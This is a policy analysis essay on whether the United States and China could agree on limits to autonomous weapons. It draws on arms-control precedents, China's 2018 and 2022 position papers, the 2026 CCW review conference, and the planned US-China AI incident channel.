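The strongest precedent for expecting China to cheat is the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, before there was a treaty. The 1972 convention banning such weapons had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year, but the West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

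That was 17 years after the signing, while cooperation in the earlier example could survive only six years of hidden cheating. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme, and there is no sign that it suffered militarily. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little battlefield use for biological weapons. So the case supports the claim that a rival may cheat on a huge scale, but not the conclusion that America should reject limits on itself. The comparison with drones is imperfect, because targeting software is much more useful in battle than anthrax, and a country that gave it up alone would lose more.

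Without inspections, American compliance also did not reassure the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. In 1995, governments agreed not to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The technology was nearly ready. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that year, and the Chinese state company Norinco had shown one at an arms fair, though the company reportedly stopped making it by 2000. The ban has no inspectors, but Scharre and Lamberth report that no military has fielded the weapons. They think it helped that the ban was narrow and still let armies dazzle an enemy temporarily. The ban also covered the weapon's intended effect, and such a rule stays relevant longer than a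 technical limit as technology changes.

Sceptics can fairly say that armies gave up very little. Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. They argue that a limit is more likely to last when countries fear or detest the weapon more than they value it. It also helps if the limit is clear, forces can obey it in practice, each side can see what the other is doing, and few countries have to agree. The ratings below apply these conditions to three possible rules that Scharre and Lamberth did not rate themselves.

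| Condition | Ban on all autonomous weapons | Ban on weapons that select people | Peacetime rules for drones near ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value lost | Poor | Good at sea, poor in cities | Good |
| Strong fear or disgust | Mixed | Good | Good, because both fear an accidental war |
| Clear line | Poor | Fair | Good, if the rules give distances and signals |
| Possible to obey | Poor under jamming | Fair | Good |
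| Visible compliance | Poor | Poor at first, better in a long war | Good on the surface, poor underwater |
| Few countries needed | Poor | Poor | Good |

The laser ban shows that a treaty can work without inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They call such treaties fragile, but their count doesn't measure how often countries broke them. They counted 17 agreements with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026. A drone treaty with inspectors would go against that trend.

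### Rules for drones that meet at sea

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a good model for the peacetime rules in the table. The American and Soviet navies signed it after their ships had harassed each other for years. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres, established ways to communicate and set up regular meetings. Collisions and near misses became fewer and less severe, according to Tom Shugart's CNAS report *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), though Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ones in the 1980s.

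*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. The idea has had little attention. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one workshop participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money, had given CNAS $100,000 for the work, so it had some interest in presenting the subject as neglected.

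Under an agreement like this, drones would keep a safe distance from crewed ships and give warnings on agreed frequencies, and a government would announce when it had lost control of one. Shugart's report favours rules about what others can observe, such as a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts. Existing agreements between the two militaries would need changes to cover uncrewed ships.

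Sceptics reply that such rules can't stop a government that wants a confrontation. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones despite a safety agreement, and a drone agreement would not have prevented a Russian aircraft from colliding with an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea in March 2023. In a crisis, a broken rule might even give the other side an excuse to escalate. A government might also falsely claim to have lost control of a drone.

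Rules can do some good even when they fail to prevent a clash. Chinese and Indian troops fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, but they mostly used fists and clubs instead of guns, which CNAS thinks probably saved lives. Lawfare points out that agreed rules also give governments language for accusing a violator, which is useful when a technology leaves little evidence of intent.

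Marking drones to show how autonomous they are, an idea CNAS raised in 2021, would be less reliable. The mark would show what the owner claimed, and Shugart says outsiders can't readily verify whether a drone is autonomous or remotely controlled. A navy might also hesitate to reveal which boats had no one at the controls, because an opponent could provoke them to learn how their software reacts. Marking whether a boat is armed would be more practical, since observers can sometimes see the weapons.

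The two countries could also keep armed drones out of certain areas. Radar and satellites would detect a surface drone that entered one, but probably not an underwater drone. Agreeing on the areas would be difficult because China claims most of the South China Sea, and an American promise to stay out of part of it could look like acceptance of that claim. A moving zone around each crewed warship would avoid the territorial question.

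Cut-off mechanisms address a different danger, that drones beyond radio contact might keep fighting after leaders agree to a ceasefire. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. A drone with a timer that shut it off after six hours could prolong a war by six hours at most. The United States already uses landmines that deactivate themselves. A recall signal would work faster, but an enemy who learned to imitate it could recall the whole fleet.

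Neither device would stop the other side's drones, and a rival couldn't easily confirm that the timers were there. The devices also wouldn't provide the kind of automatic halt that helped stop the flash crash. Scharre said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that nobody can call a timeout in a war.

The United States and China could also compare how they test autonomous weapons. CNAS's 2021 proposals included common testing standards and sharing civilian research on AI safety. A military could publish standards and then ignore them, and neither country would share detailed results showing where its weapons fail. But they could discuss, without revealing much, how to test software in unfamiliar weather or how to investigate an accident.

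China's attitude to verification could limit all these steps. According to Shugart's report, Chinese experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side and that trust should come first. American officials more often expect verification to create trust. Chinese officials also prefer checks involving many countries to checks between two. Rules that each navy can monitor with its own radar, without foreign inspectors, avoid some of this disagreement.

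### Restraint without a bargain

Some limits are worth keeping even if the other side ignores them. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners caught with one. Germany needed no promise in return, because the danger to its own soldiers outweighed the bayonet's usefulness.

One country's restraint can also lead to a wider agreement. In 1972, the United States renounced environmental warfare, such as changing the weather to harm an enemy, and a treaty banning it followed in 1977.

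Japan's history is a warning on the other side. Its rulers let firearms decline for about 250 years after 1600, which kept order at home while no stronger power threatened the country. But when an American squadron arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal guns were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while the American guns fired 64-pound shot. Japan had stopped improving the technology, which is much riskier than restricting a weapon while keeping the ability to build and operate it.

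A useful test is whether Washington would want a rule even if it knew that Beijing would ignore it.

| American limit | Worth keeping alone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing before fielding | Yes | A faulty drone endangers American forces and may fail when they need it |
| Human approval for armed peacetime patrols | Yes | It lowers the risk of starting a war and costs little while the radio works |
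| Timers and records of each attack | Usually | They help with ceasefires and accident investigations, though a timer can end a useful mission early |
| No nuclear weapons on drones | Yes | Losing control of one would be disastrous, and the United States has other ways to deliver them |
| No autonomous hunting of launchers that may be nuclear | Uncertain | It could calm a crisis, but only if Beijing believed it |
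| No autonomous attacks on an invasion fleet | Probably not | Jamming could leave Taiwan's defenders with far fewer usable weapons |
| No research on target selection | No | A rival could take years to catch |

Shugart's report recommends that the United States, together with allies, announce rules for its own drones first and reserve the right to suspend those rules. If a rule already serves American interests, announcing it first gives up little that Washington could trade for a Chinese promise, because China is unlikely to believe a threat to drop it. The limits to save for negotiation are those that would hurt the United States if it kept them alone, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on ships.

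## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Holding back a limit to trade in negotiations makes sense only if Beijing might give something in return. The falling-behind argument depends on Beijing refusing to do so, or signing an agreement and then cheating. China's statements and votes are some evidence of whether it would refuse. They are little evidence of whether it would cheat, because China has made almost no promises about autonomous weapons that it could have broken.

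### A ban on use but not development

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols each cover one kind of weapon. One bans blinding lasers, and in 2016 China proposed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons modelled on that ban.

In April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, pointed out that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous swarms.

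A ban on use alone is a normal kind of treaty, though the timing looks cynical. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries keep making it. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but none used it against the others, at least partly because each expected retaliation in kind. The rule failed where the victim couldn't retaliate, as when Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China.

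A ban on use could therefore suit two countries that both had autonomous drones ready, but it would do less for a country that had none. It would also remove the best objection to a limit by letting American laboratories keep working. But poison gas rarely decided a battle, so armies gave up less by leaving it in storage than they would by leaving drones there.

### The five conditions for an "unacceptable" weapon

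A ban on use also depends on which weapons it covers. China's 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, and a 2022 paper used the same five to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which governments should prohibit. An unacceptable weapon is:

- lethal, with enough explosive or other means to kill
- fully autonomous, with no human intervention or control during the whole task
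- impossible to stop once it has started
- indiscriminate, killing and maiming regardless of conditions and targets
- able to evolve, which means learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected

The paper's wording is loose, but having one characteristic can't be enough to ban a weapon, because the first alone would ban every rifle. On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five, and very few would. The table applies the five characteristics to weapons discussed earlier.

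| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Unstoppable | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, the Israeli radar hunter | Yes | Yes, after launch | Probably, in early versions | No | No |
| Launcher-hunting drone with no radio link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes, until its timer runs out | No | No |
| Armed drone boat whose operator can call off attacks | Yes | No | No | No | No |
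| Old-fashioned landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone clears it | Often | No |

Neither China nor the United States would give up anything by accepting this ban, which covers only weapons that meet all five conditions. To meet them, a drone would have to expand its own list of targets during a mission, attack without distinguishing soldiers from civilians and ignore every order to return. An old landmine comes closer to the definition than any drone either country is known to have. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and no sensible commander would want a weapon that could attack its own side.

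The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which governments would regulate rather than ban. It says these weapons may be highly autonomous but must always stay under human control. They must comply with the law of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

Under China's definitions, the launcher-hunting drone isn't unacceptable, because it discriminates between targets, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it in flight. The Pentagon could approve the same drone under Directive 3000.09, so a binding rule based on China's definition of acceptable weapons could be stricter than the directive. Such a rule would resemble the ones that the Senate committee wrote in June 2026.

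Chinese diplomats might not accept that interpretation. They could say that a drone with a recall signal is under human control even if jamming blocks the signal, or that a commander who chooses the search area controls everything that follows. The paper doesn't settle these questions, which matter more than the five conditions because most of the disputed weapons fall between the two categories.

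### What Washington has offered instead

US administrations of both parties have opposed a binding treaty, arguing that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, that a definition written today could soon be out of date, and that more accurate weapons could spare civilians. In 2023 the Biden administration and six allies proposed a text that would prohibit autonomous weapons that no force could use lawfully. Although Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether to write a treaty, both wanted a narrow ban, and the 2023 text, like China's definition, mostly covers weapons that are already illegal.

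Washington preferred a commitment without legal force. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it agree that they should conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them throughout their service, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this restates Directive 3000.09 in a form other countries can adopt. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

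The second Trump administration stopped supporting even weak international texts. The United States had voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but voted against the next one in 2025. In February 2026, at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

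By November 2025, the Trump administration had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. At the APEC summit a year later, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported. For autonomous weapons, the administration has proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

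The case against a binding treaty doesn't explain the American refusal at A Coruña, because that text had no legal force and the Biden administration had signed similar ones. The case itself is respectable. Courts, journalists and Congress would hold an American government to its promise, while nobody inside China could do the same to the Communist Party, so the United States would give up more by signing. The United States also already publishes its own rules, and China does not.

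The table lists the main occasions on which each government had to take a position. It includes only the first and latest of the General Assembly's resolutions.

| Date | Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action at the first military AI summit, in The Hague | Signed | Signed |
| 2023 | American political declaration | Wrote it | Has not endorsed it |
| December 2023 | First General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
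| September 2024 | Blueprint at the second summit, in Seoul | Signed | Did not sign |
| November 2024 | Statement by the two presidents on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 2026 | Principles at the third summit, in A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| October 2026 | General Assembly committee's call for negotiations | Against | Abstained |
| November 2026 | Binding mandate at the CCW conference | Opposed | Not reported |
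| November 2026 | Weaker mandate that the conference adopted | Did not block | Did not block |

China signed fewer texts after 2023, and the United States went from supporting weak texts to opposing them. Judging by what China has signed, American officials can fairly say that it won't accept limits. Chinese officials could say the same of the United States, citing the October vote.

### How the Geneva conference lost the word "negotiate"

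On October 29, 2026, 163 countries supported the resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, and nine countries abstained. Of the countries taking part, 92% supported the resolution. However, the General Assembly can't write a protocol to the CCW, and CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol.

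The CCW's members were to meet for their five-yearly review conference on 16 November. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

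Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Once the talks began, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text as it weakened:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as a substitute for "protocol".
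3. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. It no longer specified that the instrument would be binding.
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

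Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he had an interest in the outcome. In his account, Russia and the United States both weakened the text, and Russia then made the final objections. The two countries had also weakened the experts' report in September. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding mandate and reports that around 100 countries support one.

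The mandate gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open". It is, but any member can block one in 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less patient, saying "Diplomats are very slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

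Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor China joined those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from buying them, but it probably wouldn't bind the US or Chinese military, the two that the falling-behind argument is about.

### China's part in the outcome

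China's role at the conference is harder to establish. It was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, and published accounts don't list it among the opponents. The decision needed consensus, so China must have been willing to let the final text through, but so were Russia and the United States.

Because Russia was already objecting, a Chinese delegation that wanted to prevent a treaty could stay quiet. But China could also have supported negotiations, pleasing about 100 governments with little risk that it would ever have to accept a treaty. It passed up a similar chance when it abstained in October. This suggests that Beijing is wary of even appearing to commit itself. It may also have wanted to avoid isolating Moscow, an important partner.

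The Straits Times quotes the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde as calling China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The description fits both China's papers and its votes. China has supported a ban for years without making clear whether the ban would cover any weapon it plans to build.

### What the two presidents have agreed

Talks between the two governments have produced fewer documents but one clear promise. Before Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two leaders were ready to announce a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. They announced only that their governments would talk about AI. The following April, neither the Pentagon nor the White House would tell Bajak whether drone swarms might be on the agenda, and China's foreign ministry didn't reply.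 Officials met in Geneva that May and announced no agreement.

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Two months before the Peru meeting, China had declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, which included a longer passage on the subject.

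China gave up little by promising not to let software decide on nuclear war, since the party was never likely to allow that, and neither side can verify that the other is complying. The promise also allows AI to watch for incoming missiles and advise the people who decide. But it does show that China will sometimes accept a limit it has already refused in another form. A short statement between equals may have suited Beijing better than a long document drafted by other governments. The promise is weaker evidence that China would accept limits on weapons the PLA wants.

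Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement on AI in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

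If a software fault caused an American drone boat to ram a Chinese coastguard ship, officials in Washington might not know whether to use an AI incident channel, even though this is the kind of accident for which a channel would be most useful. The experts who described likely uses to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave other examples. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, described an AI agent breaking into websites, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described a cyberattack that accidentally shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

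The preparations also suggest a focus on civilian AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel before the September summit, and the two teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Economic officials can agree on how to report a rogue program but have no authority over the rules for military equipment such as patrol boats.

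The two militaries have had their own telephone link since 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A new channel won't help if one side doesn't answer, though the two governments might find calls easier to take if they had agreed beforehand on what the calls were for.

### Whether the November exchange took place

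On 10 November Bessent said Trump's visit to Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced AI models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't mention weapons in his reported remarks.

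Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His wording resembles that of China's 2022 paper, but he was speaking about AI in general.

The leaders had discussed AI by the end of November. There appears to be no public confirmation that officials held a separate session of the dialogue or that anyone raised autonomous weapons. The same day, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, whose diplomats in Geneva were resisting the word "negotiate". Reporters expected the three to discuss nuclear arms and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

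Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Other disputes also take up the leaders' attention. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

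### Cover, or an opening that Washington hasn't tested

Sceptics can explain nearly all of China's record as public relations by a government that plans to build autonomous weapons while sounding responsible. The ban China supports covers only the use of such weapons, and is so narrow that China would lose nothing by it. China abstains when other countries try to go further, and lets Russia take the blame. Meanwhile, the PLA asks companies for swarm software and targeting tools.

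The same record can also be read more hopefully. China called for a binding protocol when Washington opposed one, and its definition of acceptable weapons includes a requirement that the Pentagon doesn't impose. It accepted the statement on nuclear weapons after American officials had pressed for it. The party's reluctance to delegate decisions also supports this reading. These facts suggest which limits Beijing would object to least, though they don't prove that it wants any.

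Washington has tested China's willingness to accept limits mainly by asking it to endorse principles that Americans wrote. China refused, perhaps because it disliked the principles or because it didn't want to follow an American lead. A test based on China's own words would be more informative. The United States could propose that in peacetime neither country will send an armed drone near the other's ships unless a person can suspend it at any moment. China has already said that acceptable weapons must allow such control, so it would have some trouble explaining a refusal.

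China's answer to a proposal for such a limit could change American officials' estimate of whether it would comply. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 30% chance that it would. Suppose also that China would accept the proposal 70% of the time if it meant to keep the limit, and 20% of the time, for show, if it didn't. The estimate would then rise to 60% if China accepted and fall to 14% if it refused.

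In the stag hunt described earlier, a limit that would put Washington at a disadvantage if it kept it alone made sense when the probability of Chinese restraint was above one half. For a limit that Washington could quickly lift, the threshold was one fifth. With these numbers, China's acceptance would justify both kinds of limit and its refusal would justify neither, so the answer would be useful even from a government that often bluffs. If China accepted every proposal for show, Washington would learn nothing from its answer and would have to watch what Chinese drones did near its ships.

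Beijing also has reasons to doubt Washington. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine allows for fully autonomous weapons, and Washington now votes against talks it used to support. Officials in both countries argue that they can't fall behind. In 2024 Bajak reported that Chinese officials considered AI-enabled weapons inevitable and so thought China must have them too, while American officials said they had no choice but to keep pace with Beijing. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, told him that if the United States went ahead at full speed, China would most likely accelerate as well.

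Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A promise about armed patrol drone boats would be about as short as the one on nuclear weapons, but harder to keep because both navies may soon have them.
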